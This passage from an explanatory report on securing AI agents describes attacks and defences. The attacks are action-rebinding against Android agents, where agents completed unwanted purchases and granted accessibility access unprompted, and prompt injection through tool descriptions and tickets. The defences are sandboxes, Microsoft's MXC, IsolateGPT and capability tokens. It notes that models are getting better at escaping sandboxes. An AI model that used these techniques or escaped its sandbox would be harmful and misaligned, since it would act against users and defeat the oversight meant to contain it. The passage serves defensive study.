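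Malware running under the manager's account can replace parts of the browser, record what the manager types, or wait until the browser decrypts a password and then take it. The malware could also switch off any defence the browser added, because that defence would run with the same permissions. Browser makers prefer to leave this protection to the operating system rather than promise something they couldn't deliver.

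For the Nx malware, this argument mostly holds. The script already had the developer's permissions and would have stolen the credentials it collected itself even if the AI tools had refused to start.

The argument doesn't apply to planted instructions, because it assumes the attacker can already run programs. A web page that saves a text file can't run programs on the user's computer, and neither can a stranger who contributes to a shared project. They can do so only if the agent follows their instructions, which makes the agent a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The host application could defend against these attackers because they can't switch off its defences.

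Even against real malware, agent makers have reasons to do more than browser makers do. Malware that runs for only a minute can leave instructions for an agent, and because the instructions are only text, they may well survive after antivirus software deletes the malware. Other malware leaves things behind too, but security teams have had decades to learn where to look for them.

Agents also make stolen access easier to use. To move money through the manager's browser, a thief would normally have to write code for that bank's website. An agent can work out how to use an unfamiliar site, so the thief could just describe the goal. The browser makers are right that malware could in principle do this without an agent, but many thieves wouldn't have bothered to write it.

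### Chrome's partial exception

In July 2024 Google made a partial exception to its own rule. Chrome on Windows had been encrypting cookies with a key tied to the user's login, which protected them from other users, but any program running under that login could use Windows to decrypt them. Google's replacement, App-Bound Encryption, adds a service that runs with higher privileges than the user and checks that a request comes from Chrome before decrypting anything. The photo-resizing tool would fail that check, and it couldn't turn the service off because the service runs outside the manager's account.

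Google designed App-Bound Encryption to force cookie thieves into actions that antivirus software is more likely to notice, and did not claim that it would stop all malware. A program with administrator rights can still get the cookies, and so can one that inserts its own code into Chrome. Within about two months, sellers of data-stealing malware were advertising ways around the encryption. Some thieves turned to Chrome's remote debugging feature, which lets another program control the browser, and in 2025 Google stopped that feature from working on a user's normal profile. The encryption seems to have made theft harder without preventing it.

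A host application could protect the shop's payment key in the same way. But this encryption protects a stored secret only from programs that try to read it. The Nx script did not need to steal the key to an AI tool, because it could start the tool and give it orders. The encryption is also a poor fit for instruction files, since people need to edit them with ordinary software. A separate account or Windows session for the agent would cover more of these cases, though it is less convenient.

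### How an agent gets around a phone's barriers

Android avoids most of the same-account problem by giving each app its own identity and private storage. A photo-resizing app can't open the bank app's files, and it needs the user's permission to use the camera or send a text message.

A phone agent is useful because it can act across these barriers. It takes a screenshot, sometimes with a list of the buttons and text fields on the screen, and sends this to a model. The model chooses the next step, and the agent taps or types. This requires unusually broad access, often through the accessibility features that Android provides for people with disabilities. Whatever app is on the screen treats the agent's taps as the user's own.

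Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Permission Manipulation*, found that an ordinary app can exploit the time an agent takes to choose an action after looking at the screen. They call the attack "action rebinding" because it attaches an action meant for one app to another. In their main example, a user asks an agent to write something down in a notes app. The agent looks at the screen and chooses the button for a new note. Before it taps, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same place, so the agent's tap buys something.

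The attack breaks what the researchers call visual atomicity, the assumption that the screen stays the same between when the agent looks and when it acts. Security engineers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". It can happen by accident, for example if a call comes in just before the agent taps and the tap answers the phone. Android lets an app open another app without special permission, and it delivers a tap to whatever is at that spot on the screen. The agents did not check which app would receive the tap.

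Here, the model chooses the right button for the screen it sees and never reads a hostile instruction, so training it to resist prompt injection doesn't help, and neither does filtering the text it reads.

For the attack to work, the user must install the hostile app and give the agent a task that involves it. The attacker must also know where the buttons are on that kind of phone and roughly how long the agent takes to respond, but can learn both beforehand on a similar device. The attack is more likely to succeed if nobody is looking at the phone, since a person would see the wrong app appear.

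### What happened to six agents

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents, mostly on a Pixel phone. They tried to make each one carry out 15 unwanted tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app, taking a photo, deleting files and buying something online. Some tasks needed one tap and others needed several in a row. Two of the agents couldn't buy things online, so the table lists 14 tasks for each of them.

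The last column shows a separate test of the "are you sure?" dialogs that appear before a deletion. The hostile app first showed a harmless-looking message that made the deletion seem like part of the task.

| Agent | Unwanted tasks completed | Confirmations accepted after a misleading message |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 15 of 15 | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 14 of 14 | 4 of 10 |
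| MobiAgent | 13 of 14 | 6 of 10 |
| AutoGLM | 13 of 15 | 10 of 10 |
| AppAgent | 10 of 15 | 3 of 10 |

The researchers report a 100% success rate for attacks that redirect a single tap to the wrong app. Longer attacks were less reliable. Seven of the eight failures in the table came from the screen layout or from how an agent picks what to tap, rather than from the agent resisting the attack. AppAgent, for instance, chooses from a list of on-screen elements that leaves out notifications, which some of the longer attacks relied on.

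Confirmation dialogs worked fairly well unless the attacker first gave the agent a misleading message. The six agents accepted one confirmation out of 60 without the message and 34 with it. The paper's abstract gives the increase as "from 0% to up to 100%", but only AutoGLM reached 100%. This part of the attack depends on fooling the model, and the agents in this test used fairly small or inexpensive models, so better ones might resist it.

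Many of the longer attacks worked because the agents were persistent. An agent that ended up in the wrong app usually went back to the hostile app to try again, which gave the attacker another turn. Android makes it tedious to give an app control through the accessibility features because that control is so powerful. But when the hostile app opened the right settings page, agents often completed the remaining steps unprompted and granted the access.

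None of the 67 malware scanners that VirusTotal runs flagged the hostile app. The researchers describe the app as having no dangerous permissions, which slightly overstates the case. One scanner rated its request to show notifications as dangerous, and recent versions of Android ask the user before allowing them. But only some of the longer attacks needed notifications, and many harmless apps request the same permission.

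### Why more thinking makes this attack easier

Qian and colleagues measured the time between looking and acting for five of the six agents. The average ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Most of that time was spent on the model's reasoning and the round trip to a remote server.

Developers often make an agent safer by having it reason longer, or check its plan, before it acts. With action rebinding, the extra reasoning gives the hostile app more time to change the screen. The check doesn't catch the change because it uses the old screenshot. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, the second model that reviews each of a browser agent's actions, would have the same weakness if nothing rechecked the page afterwards.

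Qian and colleagues list this among their findings, but they don't report an experiment comparing the same agent with and without an added delay. The logic is hard to dispute, but the practical effect may be small, because attacks on single taps already worked every time against agents with a gap of four or five seconds. A longer gap could hardly raise that success rate. Faster models probably won't solve the problem soon either, because a phone can usually open another app in less than a second.

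Restricting the agent to a list of approved apps also backfired. The researchers found that a restricted agent treated the unexpected app as an error and returned to the hostile app by the quickest route. The tap had already landed by then, and the quick return made the next tap easier to arrange. The restriction failed because it affected only what the agent did after noticing the wrong app. It might have worked if the agent had checked it immediately before each tap.

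### How to close the gap

The paper calls for "context integrity", meaning that what the agent saw should still be true when it acts, but does not propose a specific defence. It reports no fix for any of the six agents.

As a first step, the agent could check which app is on the screen just before it taps, and cancel the tap if the app has changed. This check doesn't need a model, so it would take a fraction of a second. It would have stopped the purchase in the notes example. An attacker might still occasionally switch apps, by luck, in the very short gap between the check and the tap.

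Android could close even that gap by having the agent name the app each tap is for and discarding the tap if a different app is in front. Google or the phone makers would have to build this, since an agent can't add it from outside. They may also be better able to protect their own built-in agents, which can have deeper access to the system than the six in the study. Qian and colleagues did not test any built-in agents.

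Neither fix covers a change inside a single app. A dishonest shopping app could swap its own "cancel" and "buy" buttons while the agent was thinking. Comparing the whole screen with the earlier screenshot would catch this, but it would also block taps whenever an ad or a clock changed. An agent could instead compare only the area around the button. This seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody appears to have tested it against these attacks.

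A simpler option for payments is for the shop manager to require a fingerprint for each one. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, so a misdirected tap couldn't complete a payment on its own. However, the manager would have to pick up the phone for every order and would still need to read the order before approving it.

Qian and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar flaws in agents that control desktop computers. But a hostile program on the manager's laptop has easier options, because it can usually edit the agent's instructions.

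## How much do separate accounts, containers and virtual machines help?

Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines are good at limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do to a computer, but worse at protecting the agent from other software. None of them stops hostile text from reaching the model.

Companies tend to use "isolation" for two different kinds of protection. Containment protects the machine from the agent, so if a poisoned tool description persuades the shop's agent to delete the accounts folder, the attempt fails. Shielding protects the agent from other software on the machine. If the photo-resizing tool can read the agent's payment key or rewrite its instructions, the agent has no shielding, however tightly the operating system restricts the agent itself.

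Many barriers work in only one direction. A process sandbox restricts the program inside it but not programs outside it, so the photo-resizing tool can still open a sandboxed agent's files. To protect its agent with sandboxes, the shop has to sandbox the other programs too.

### What each barrier separates

The process sandbox, which browsers use for web pages, adds the least overhead of these barriers. It starts almost instantly and uses little memory. The program usually keeps running under the user's account, but the operating system refuses its requests for files or network addresses that the rules don't allow. On Linux, developers can build a sandbox from features such as Landlock, which restricts access to files, and seccomp, which restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. InfoQ (2026) describes a project called Guardian Shell that applies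 both to agents without changing the agents' code. But a sandboxed program shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel can let it escape the sandbox.

Programs running as the manager and programs running under a separate account normally can't open each other's private files. A separate session also has its own desktop and clipboard, so programs in one session can't click on windows in the other. The main drawback is the inconvenience of deciding which files the two accounts will share.

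A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, usually on top of the host's kernel. A micro-virtual machine, or micro-VM, is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Windows can run containers on a shared kernel or inside virtual machines, and Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* describes the second option as adding hardware-level isolation between each container and the host. To escape a virtual machine, an attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which is usually much harder to find than one in a shared kernel. Virtual machines also use more memory and start more slowly than containers that share the host's kernel.

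The shop could also rent a computer in the cloud for the agent. This keeps the agent off the manager's laptop altogether, but the shop has to pay for the machine, upload the files the agent needs, and trust the cloud company.

| Barrier | What the agent still shares | Containment | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The user's account and the kernel | Good if the rules are tight | Almost none |
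| Separate account and session | The kernel and any shared folders | Good | Good against ordinary programs, poor against administrators |
| Container | Usually the kernel, plus any folders passed in | Good | Poor against anyone who controls the container software |
| Micro-VM | The hypervisor and any folders passed in | Strong | Good against ordinary programs, poor against administrators of the host |
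| Remote machine | Online accounts and uploaded files | Strong for the user's own computer | Strong against programs on that computer, none against the cloud operator |

These ratings assume that the barrier has no large holes, but people make them because an agent with no files and no network connection is useless. The refund agent has to reach the payment company, so a refund prompted by a hostile ticket would leave the container through the connection it's allowed to use. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) likewise says that a local sandbox can't limit what an agent changes on GitHub once the agent has logged in to a developer's account.

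### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft has gone further than most companies in building these barriers into an ordinary desktop. In October 2025 it announced Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs from a separate account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares this to sharing a computer with a relative or colleague, who sees only the files the user shares. Agents that integrate with Windows must also carry a trusted signature, so Microsoft can block one that misbehaves.

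The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, which in the first version was a separate Windows session. The user can keep working, watch the agent or take over from it. Microsoft chose a session because it is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks. The company also said that the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries, and that it will handle flaws in them under its usual rules for security fixes. This promise matters because software companies often decline to treat an escape from an experimental feature as a security bug.

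The workspace should improve both containment and shielding. A hijacked agent can't read everything in the manager's account, and the photo-resizing tool can't normally read files stored privately under the agent's account. If the agent keeps its memory and logs there, the tool can't normally edit those either. Microsoft also wants agents to produce tamper-evident logs, which would help the manager investigate a wrongful refund.

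The shared folders weaken this protection a good deal. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning on the feature at first gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For many people, those folders hold nearly all the files they would mind losing. Preview versions from December 2025 ask for consent instead, and the user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The choice covers all six folders, so a manager who wants help with product photos may also give the agent access to the tax returns in Documents.

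Hostile text can also reach the agent through a shared folder. If the agent is allowed to read Downloads, the separate account doesn't stop it from opening a planted instruction file like the one Forever Security found there. The photo-resizing tool could plant a file in any of the six folders, because it runs under the manager's account. Giving the agent one folder made for the task would be much safer, although the files the manager put there could still contain hostile text.

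Windows also confines tool servers, which Microsoft calls agent connectors. Those on its official list of connectors run inside the agent workspace by default, and Windows asks the user before letting an agent run them. Running them in the workspace is a clear improvement, because a note-taking server there would have no automatic access to the manager's private files.

Running a connector, such as a note-taking server, inside an agent's workspace puts it on the same side of the barrier as the agent. Microsoft describes separate workspaces and permissions for different agents, but no barrier between an agent and the connectors in its own workspace. If the agent and a hostile note-taking server run under the same account, the server may be able to read the agent's keys and memory. The separate workspace would make the user's computer safer but leave the agent about as exposed to that server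 as before.

### Can Windows keep administrators out?

One unusually ambitious Microsoft principle for agents is that entities on the computer other than the agent's owner, including administrators and the "local system" account that Windows uses for its own services, "should not have special access to an agent". If Windows enforced this, an intruder with administrator rights couldn't read the agent's memory or give it orders.

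Separate accounts and sessions can't achieve that. A Windows administrator can normally take ownership of another account's files, inspect its running programs and install software that runs in the kernel. An administrator can also change the access rules that protect the agent from the photo-resizing tool. Microsoft states the principle but doesn't describe a mechanism that would enforce it against a hostile administrator.

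It may have meant something more modest, for instance that being an administrator shouldn't be enough to let someone command other people's agents. Windows could enforce this with ordinary permission checks, and it would be useful on a shared office computer, where the person who manages the printers has no good reason to read the owner's conversations. An attacker who already had administrator rights could still get around the checks.

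The stronger version needs a barrier beneath the operating system. Windows already keeps some login secrets in an area that the hypervisor protects even from the main kernel. Microsoft could perhaps protect an agent's keys in a similar way. Protecting a whole agent would be much harder, because the agent has to exchange data with ordinary programs that an administrator controls. Confidential computing is a more general attempt to solve the same problem.

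The exception for the owner may matter more in practice. Session separation should stop the photo-resizing tool from clicking inside the agent's desktop, but the Nx malware gave its victims' AI tools a task without clicking on anything. Microsoft doesn't explain how Windows would distinguish a request the owner typed from one sent by a program running as the owner, so even a perfectly enforced ban on administrators wouldn't stop this attack.

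### Microsoft Execution Containers

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software kit for isolating agents or parts of them. Developers write a policy that lists the files, network addresses and other resources a program may use. MXC applies the policy using whichever type of isolation suits the job. Developers can therefore move from a process sandbox to stronger isolation without learning a new system.

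Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two options for the preview. Process isolation is for quick jobs, such as running code that the model has just written. Session isolation is for longer work and gives the agent its own account, which should prevent other programs from faking its windows or sending it false keystrokes. Microsoft had not yet added micro-VMs but planned to, citing research suggesting that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

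The later announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's settings, but not change those settings. If the agent tries to change them as a shortcut, MXC should block the change, whether the attempt comes from the model or a plugin. The contained program can't control the policy, so it can't grant itself more access.

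The preview was some way behind the announcement. In notes published with the code, Microsoft warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary yet, and said that some policies were known to be too permissive. On Windows, the preview couldn't yet block outgoing connections or filter them by destination, although the blog post had presented restrictions on network access as one of the main uses of process isolation.

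Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October. The table shows how the main parts have changed.

| Part | June 2026 | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Early preview | Generally available since October |
| Session isolation | Early preview, without an interactive desktop | Included in October's list of options |
| Linux containers on Windows | Planned | Public preview since 29 June |
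| Micro-VMs | Planned | Experimental in October |
| Company-wide policies for agents | Planned | Private preview in November, for process isolation only |
| Separate identity for agent activity | Planned | Due "soon" as of October |

*MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) describes policies that let a company set folders to "deny", "read-only" or "read-write", either for one agent or for every known agent that uses MXC. For Linux containers, Microsoft lets administrators restrict the sources of new container images (Microsoft, 2026), which helps with registries' supply-chain problems.

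Nair also explains why an agent's separate identity matters. A company may block an employee from email because the employee's laptop fails a security check. If an agent can still open the inbox, the employee can ask it what the messages say. The employee is then using the agent's access to get around the block, and a container around the agent doesn't prevent this if the container's policy permits the email service.

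Microsoft had promised to deal with the permissive policies before making MXC more widely available. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the finished version, so it is unclear how well it withstands a determined attacker. Even so, a rule enforced by the operating system is better than a folder list that a tool server can ignore.

### What coding agents put in the sandbox

GitHub Copilot's command-line agent was an early adopter of MXC and uses process isolation to restrict the code it generates. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists OpenAI's Codex among the other agents that support MXC on Windows, with support for Anthropic's Claude Code still to come. Codex and Claude Code already had their own sandboxes, built on features of macOS and Linux.

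That difference will probably disappear soon. How much of the agent goes inside the barrier matters more. MXC can contain a single command, a plugin, a tool, the host application or the whole agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup for coding agents in which the agent runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers.

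This makes sense for containment, because generated code is the part most likely to damage the developer's files. It also keeps the agent fast and lets it work in the developer's usual folders. A container that could write only to the project folder would probably have stopped Codex from changing its own settings in Forever Security's test.

MXC does very little to shield the agent from other software. The host application, its settings and its saved conversations stay in the user's session, where every program running under that account can reach them. Malware like the Nx script could still start the agent, perhaps with containment switched off. A company can prevent the agent from running uncontained by setting a policy that makes MXC compulsory, but the malware could still command the agent inside the permitted folders.

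Millward reports that agents using MXC will also be able to explain that a task has failed for lack of permission, and to ask the user or an administrator for wider access. This is sensible, because people would soon abandon a sandbox that failed without explanation. But a hijacked agent can make the same request, and the user or administrator has only the agent's account of why the access is needed.

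Developers on Linux have other choices, including gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a program and the kernel, and Kata Containers, which runs containers in small virtual machines. InfoQ concluded in June that no single security model for agents had yet become standard. This is a nuisance for small businesses, because the sandboxes advertised with two agents may restrict quite different things.

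### One sandbox for each tool server

The barriers described so far mostly enclose the agent. The shop could instead put each local tool server in its own sandbox. The research system AgentBound does this, using a list of permissions for each server modelled on those that Android apps declare. Developers can also do it with MXC, which can sandbox tools and plugins as well as whole agents.

If the note-taking server could open only its own notes folder, that one restriction would stop it from reading the shop's payment key and from rewriting the agent's instructions. It wouldn't help against a remote server, which never had access to the computer.

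However, separate sandboxes don't separate the text in the model's context window. If the shop ran its ticket, payment and note-taking servers in separate virtual machines, none of them could read another's memory. The model would still read the text from all three together, and could still request a refund because of something in a note.

An operating system can't fix this from outside, because it can detect that the host application is sending text to a model but can't determine which sentence in that text led to which tool call. Separating the servers' influence requires separating what each model reads.

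### A separate model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024; presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025) describes an early system that runs each third-party app in its own process, with its own memory and its own instance of the model. A trusted hub receives the user's request, selects the app to handle it, and passes on only the data that app needs.

Apps can't communicate with each other directly. Suppose an email app needs a file from a cloud drive. Its model detects that the app needs help, and an ordinary program with no language model sends the hub a request in a fixed format. The hub asks the user, forwards the request to the cloud-drive app, and returns the answer in the same way. Requests in the wrong format are not forwarded.

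IsolateGPT keeps each app's context separate. In one test, a user asked for the cheaper of two taxi services, and one of the taxi apps contained an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fare. In an otherwise similar system where the apps shared a context, the model followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model that ran the app containing it, and that model never handled the rival's fare. A fresh model that ran no app then compared the two prices.

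The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended version of an existing benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a request for the user's permission, and the hub attached a warning to each one. Those attacks could succeed only if the user agreed. Wu and colleagues report no tests of how real users would respond, so the results don't give a success rate for attacks on IsolateGPT. Warnings meant for suspicious requests should hold people's attention better than constant approval requests, unless they also appear often for harmless ones.

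IsolateGPT completed the benchmark's ordinary tasks as accurately as the system without isolation. It was slower, and the delay depended heavily on how many apps a request needed.

| Kind of request | Number tested | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
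| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of the requests. This understates the delay where isolation between apps matters most, which is when a request needs several apps, because 62 of the 103 requests needed one or none. For requests that needed several, the average time roughly doubled. The tests granted every permission automatically, so the times exclude any wait for a person to answer. But the prototype also started each app from scratch every time, which a finished product could avoid. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Models have become far cheaper since then, so the extra cost probably matters less now than the delay.

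The design has two weaknesses relevant to tool servers. Attacks within a single app are outside its scope, so a hostile email can still mislead the email app about other emails. The hub also uses its own language model to choose between apps, and that model reads every app's description. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the descriptions, but an attacker could change one after approval, as in a rug pull, to try to influence the same component that decides when to warn the user.

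A design like this would keep the note-taking server's tool description away from the model that issues the shop's refunds, so a false refund rule hidden in that description would not affect payments. But the shop connected the server so that the refund agent would know about repeat complaints, which means the agent still needs at least some information from the notes. The shop could limit each answer to a number, such as how many refunds a customer has had. That would leave no room for hidden instructions, but the server could still send the wrong number.

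## Can capability tokens limit what a hijacked agent does?

Capability tokens can limit a hijacked agent quite tightly if someone can specify in advance what the agent should be allowed to do. An agent whose token permits one refund of up to $50 to one customer can't empty the shop's account, however badly a hostile note has misled the model, but it can still refund $40 to a customer who doesn't deserve it.

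A capability token is an unforgeable credential that permits specific actions on specific objects, and its holder can narrow its permissions before passing it on. The shop's agent probably has a much cruder credential now, a payment key that works for any refund to any customer. This is close to ambient authority, because the key gives the agent the same power whether the manager or a stranger's ticket prompted the request.

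### How a capability answers the confused deputy

In Hardy's story, a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, and the compiler used its own permission to write to it. In a capability system, the user would have had to provide a capability, which both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user had no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't have provided one. The compiler would have used the user's capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, without having to work out whose authority applied.

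*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) adapts this idea, which dates from the 1960s, to tool calls. Each capability is signed by its issuer and names one tool, the inputs it may receive, the type of operation (read, write or execute) and an expiry time. Before every call, software outside the model checks the call against the capability. The design also restricts which tool may follow which, since calls that are harmless separately can be harmful together, such as reading the customer records and then sending an email.

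An agent is harder to fix than the compiler, though, because the shop wants some tickets to lead to refunds. Somebody therefore has to rely partly on what a stranger wrote when giving the agent authority to issue a refund.

### Bearer tokens and sender-constrained tokens

Most online services use bearer tokens because they are simple and fast. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so if the photo-resizing tool copies one from the host application's settings file, the tool can use it until it expires.

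A sender-constrained token works only with a private key held by the legitimate client. The client uses the key to produce a fresh proof for each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This helps most when a token leaks from a server or a log. It helps less against malware on the manager's laptop, which may be able to copy the private key too, or tell the agent to make the request.

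Either type of token can grant broad permissions. A sender-constrained token that allows every refund the shop could make is still dangerous if the agent holding it is misled. The remedy is attenuation, adding restrictions to a token before passing it on.

### How macaroons work

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple way to limit what a token allows. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of restrictions, called caveats. Anyone holding a macaroon can add a caveat without contacting the issuer, but nobody can remove an existing one.

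Macaroons use HMAC, a keyed hash that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short fingerprint. Nobody can compute the fingerprint without the key, or work out the key from the fingerprint. In a macaroon, each fingerprint becomes the key for the next one.

Suppose the payment company has a secret key K and issues the shop a macaroon that has a random identifier N and allows refunds from the shop's account. At 2:30 pm the host application opens a ticket from customer 4471. It adds three caveats to the macaroon before the model reads anything.

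| Message added | Who adds it | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| N | Payment company | s0 = HMAC(K, N) |
| customer = 4471 | Host application | s1 = HMAC(s0, "customer = 4471") |
| amount ≤ $50 | Host application | s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ $50") |
| time < 2:35 pm | Host application | s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2:35 pm") |

The narrowed macaroon contains N, the three caveats and only the last signature, s3. When it arrives with a refund request, the payment company recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s3. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

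To delete the time limit, a thief would need s2, the signature that goes with the first two caveats. The thief has s3 but can't compute s2 from it. Adding a looser caveat, such as "amount ≤ $500", doesn't help because the $50 caveat still applies. But the host application has to keep the original macaroon where the agent's tools and neighbouring software can't read it, because anyone who finds s0 can use the macaroon without any caveats.

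### What the refund token blocks

| Misuse | Does the token block it? |
|---|---|
| Refund a different customer | Yes |
| Refund $500 | Yes |
| Use a stolen copy the next day | Yes |
| Use a stolen copy within five minutes | No, unless the token is also sender-constrained |
| Refund the same customer $50 ten times | No, unless the payment company tracks its use |
| Refund $40 to this customer for a kettle that arrived intact | No |

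The ten refunds get through because the payment company checks the $50 limit separately for each request. To stop them, the token needs a caveat that allows only one use, and the payment company has to record which tokens the shop has used.

No caveat about customers, amounts or times can stop the last misuse, because it looks just like the refund that the token exists to permit. The shop could require more evidence with a third-party caveat, Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation, which makes a request valid only with a fresh proof from another service. For instance, a caveat could require the manager's approval from a phone, and the payment company would not need any prior relationship with the approval service. As with other approval steps, the manager may approve a plausible but undeserved refund.

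The timing of the caveat also matters. The host application can safely name customer 4471 because it knows who submitted the ticket. If the model read the ticket first and then chose the customer for the caveat, hostile text in the ticket could lead it to restrict the token to the wrong customer.

Macaroons have practical drawbacks. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also forge macaroons. Madden (2024) points out that they also lack a formal standard. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival system, adds that caveats are too simple to express time limits or budgets. That seems too harsh, since Birgisson and colleagues' own examples include time limits, and a budget mainly requires a service that keeps count.

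Attenuation suits groups of agents that pass work to one another. In the *CAPMAS* (2026) design, a coordinating agent holds a broad macaroon and narrows it to company projects before delegating to a second agent. With an ordinary identity token, the second agent would also inherit the first agent's access to personnel records. OAuth, the usual system for granting apps access to online accounts, also lets an agent exchange a broad token for a narrower one, but the agent has to contact an authorisation server each time. *AIP* notes that Google DeepMind has proposed a macaroon-based token for the same purpose.

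### What OAuth establishes in MCP

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth to control access to remote tool servers. Under its July 2026 rules (*Authorization*, 2026), the host application gets an access token from an authorisation server, usually after the user logs in and agrees. The token lists scopes, which are broad permissions such as reading or writing files. The host should request only the scopes it needs.

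Each token is for one tool server, and a server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. If the shop's note-taking server tried to use its own token at the payment server, the payment server should refuse it, which protects against a dishonest server impersonating the shop to another server.

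*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements in the July revision, including a stricter check of which authorisation server sent a response. Tabata stresses that none is fundamentally new. They make it harder to confuse one server with another, but they don't narrow permissions.

OAuth in MCP leaves a good deal open:

- It is optional. Errico and colleagues cite a 2025 search that found more than 1,800 tool servers on the public internet with no authentication.
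- It doesn't cover the usual kind of local server, which the host application starts itself. Such a server takes its credentials from its surroundings, often as an ordinary key.
- The tokens are bearer tokens. The guidance recommends short lifetimes to limit the damage from theft.
- Nothing in the core specification describes a limit such as "this customer, up to $50". A server could invent a scope for it, but other software wouldn't know what it meant.

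Permissions can also grow during a task. If a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the host application should ask for a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing one. This is convenient for long tasks but the opposite of attenuation. A hijacked agent can trigger such a request just by trying something it isn't allowed to do, and the user may then be the only obstacle.

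OAuth also doesn't establish why the model made a call, or which program will carry it out.

### Authorised, but by which program?

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second of those gaps. In its example, an agent has permission to update a support ticket on a remote server. After OAuth has approved the connection, the server's operator might roll the software back to a vulnerable version or route the request through an undeclared third party. The access token remains valid even though a different program now handles the call.

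The system issues a short-lived capability, called a lease, for each risky call. The lease names the tool, the operation, the object and the permitted inputs. It also specifies which program should run, how recent the last check of that program must be, and which other services may take part. The check relies on remote attestation, which provides signed evidence of which code is running. Low-risk calls can still use ordinary OAuth.

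A component called the Execution Gate sits in front of the tool, on the provider's side. Before the tool runs, the gate works through these checks:

1. The access token is valid for this server.
2. The lease is genuine, current and based on the right versions of both sides' policies.
3. The sender holds the private key named in the lease.
4. The attestation result is recent and matches the expected program.
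5. Nobody is reusing the lease improperly.
6. The request stays within the lease's limits.

For some high-impact calls, the gate also requires a signed receipt of what happened.

Ding and colleagues compared five modes on four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of attack. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times in each mode, for 500 observations. The attacks were calling the wrong tool, executing before checking, adding a step, reusing authority from another step, downgrading or repeating a call, and changing the meaning of a request as it streamed.

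| Mode | Attacks stopped, out of 6 | Attacks missed | 95th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | 0 | All | 12.20 ms |
| OAuth with attestation at connection | 0 | All | 17.30 ms |
| Stateful least privilege (checks inputs, order of calls and declared services) | 5 | Changed stream | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only (no check of the program) | 4 | Extra step, changed stream | 11.57 ms |
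| ACLE-MCP | 6 | None | 15.34 ms |

All five modes completed every harmless task. The full system's 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of normal requests finished, was 25.7% higher than with OAuth alone. The difference was about three milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond. The figure is rough because it comes from only 40 requests per mode, and two of the modes with extra checks were faster than OAuth alone.

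The 500 observations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each attack either always worked or never worked in a given mode, so the ten repetitions added little. The researchers also designed the attacks themselves. The stateful mode stopped five of the six attacks without attestation, so most of the benefit in this test came from ordinary limits on the request.

Attestation mattered more in a separate experiment, in which Ding and colleagues removed one check at a time. Without attestation and the link to a particular program, substituted and compromised programs got through. Without the sender's proof, stolen tokens and leases worked. The attestation result also had to be recent. When the system accepted only results less than 50 milliseconds old, it caught every case in which the program changed after the check. With a limit of half a second it caught 60%, and with a limit of five seconds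 it caught none.

The researchers simulated much of the test, including the OAuth approval, the attestation and the sender's proof in the main experiments. They separately connected real login software and an emulated security chip, but only to show that the parts fit together. Real attestation hardware may be too slow to meet a 50-millisecond limit.

ACLE-MCP explicitly excludes prompt injection, bad planning by the host application, and malicious launch commands for local servers. If a note causes the shop's model to request a refund, ACLE-MCP will issue a lease for that refund and ensure that the right program pays it. It also assumes that the gate, which the provider controls, is trustworthy. The system can therefore protect the shop from an intruder who replaces an honest provider's software, but it offers much less protection against a dishonest provider.

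### Capabilities on data

A refund token limits the agent's actions regardless of what prompted them. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks what prompted each action. It goes further than IsolateGPT, which kept each app's text in a separate model, by also controlling how data moves between tools.

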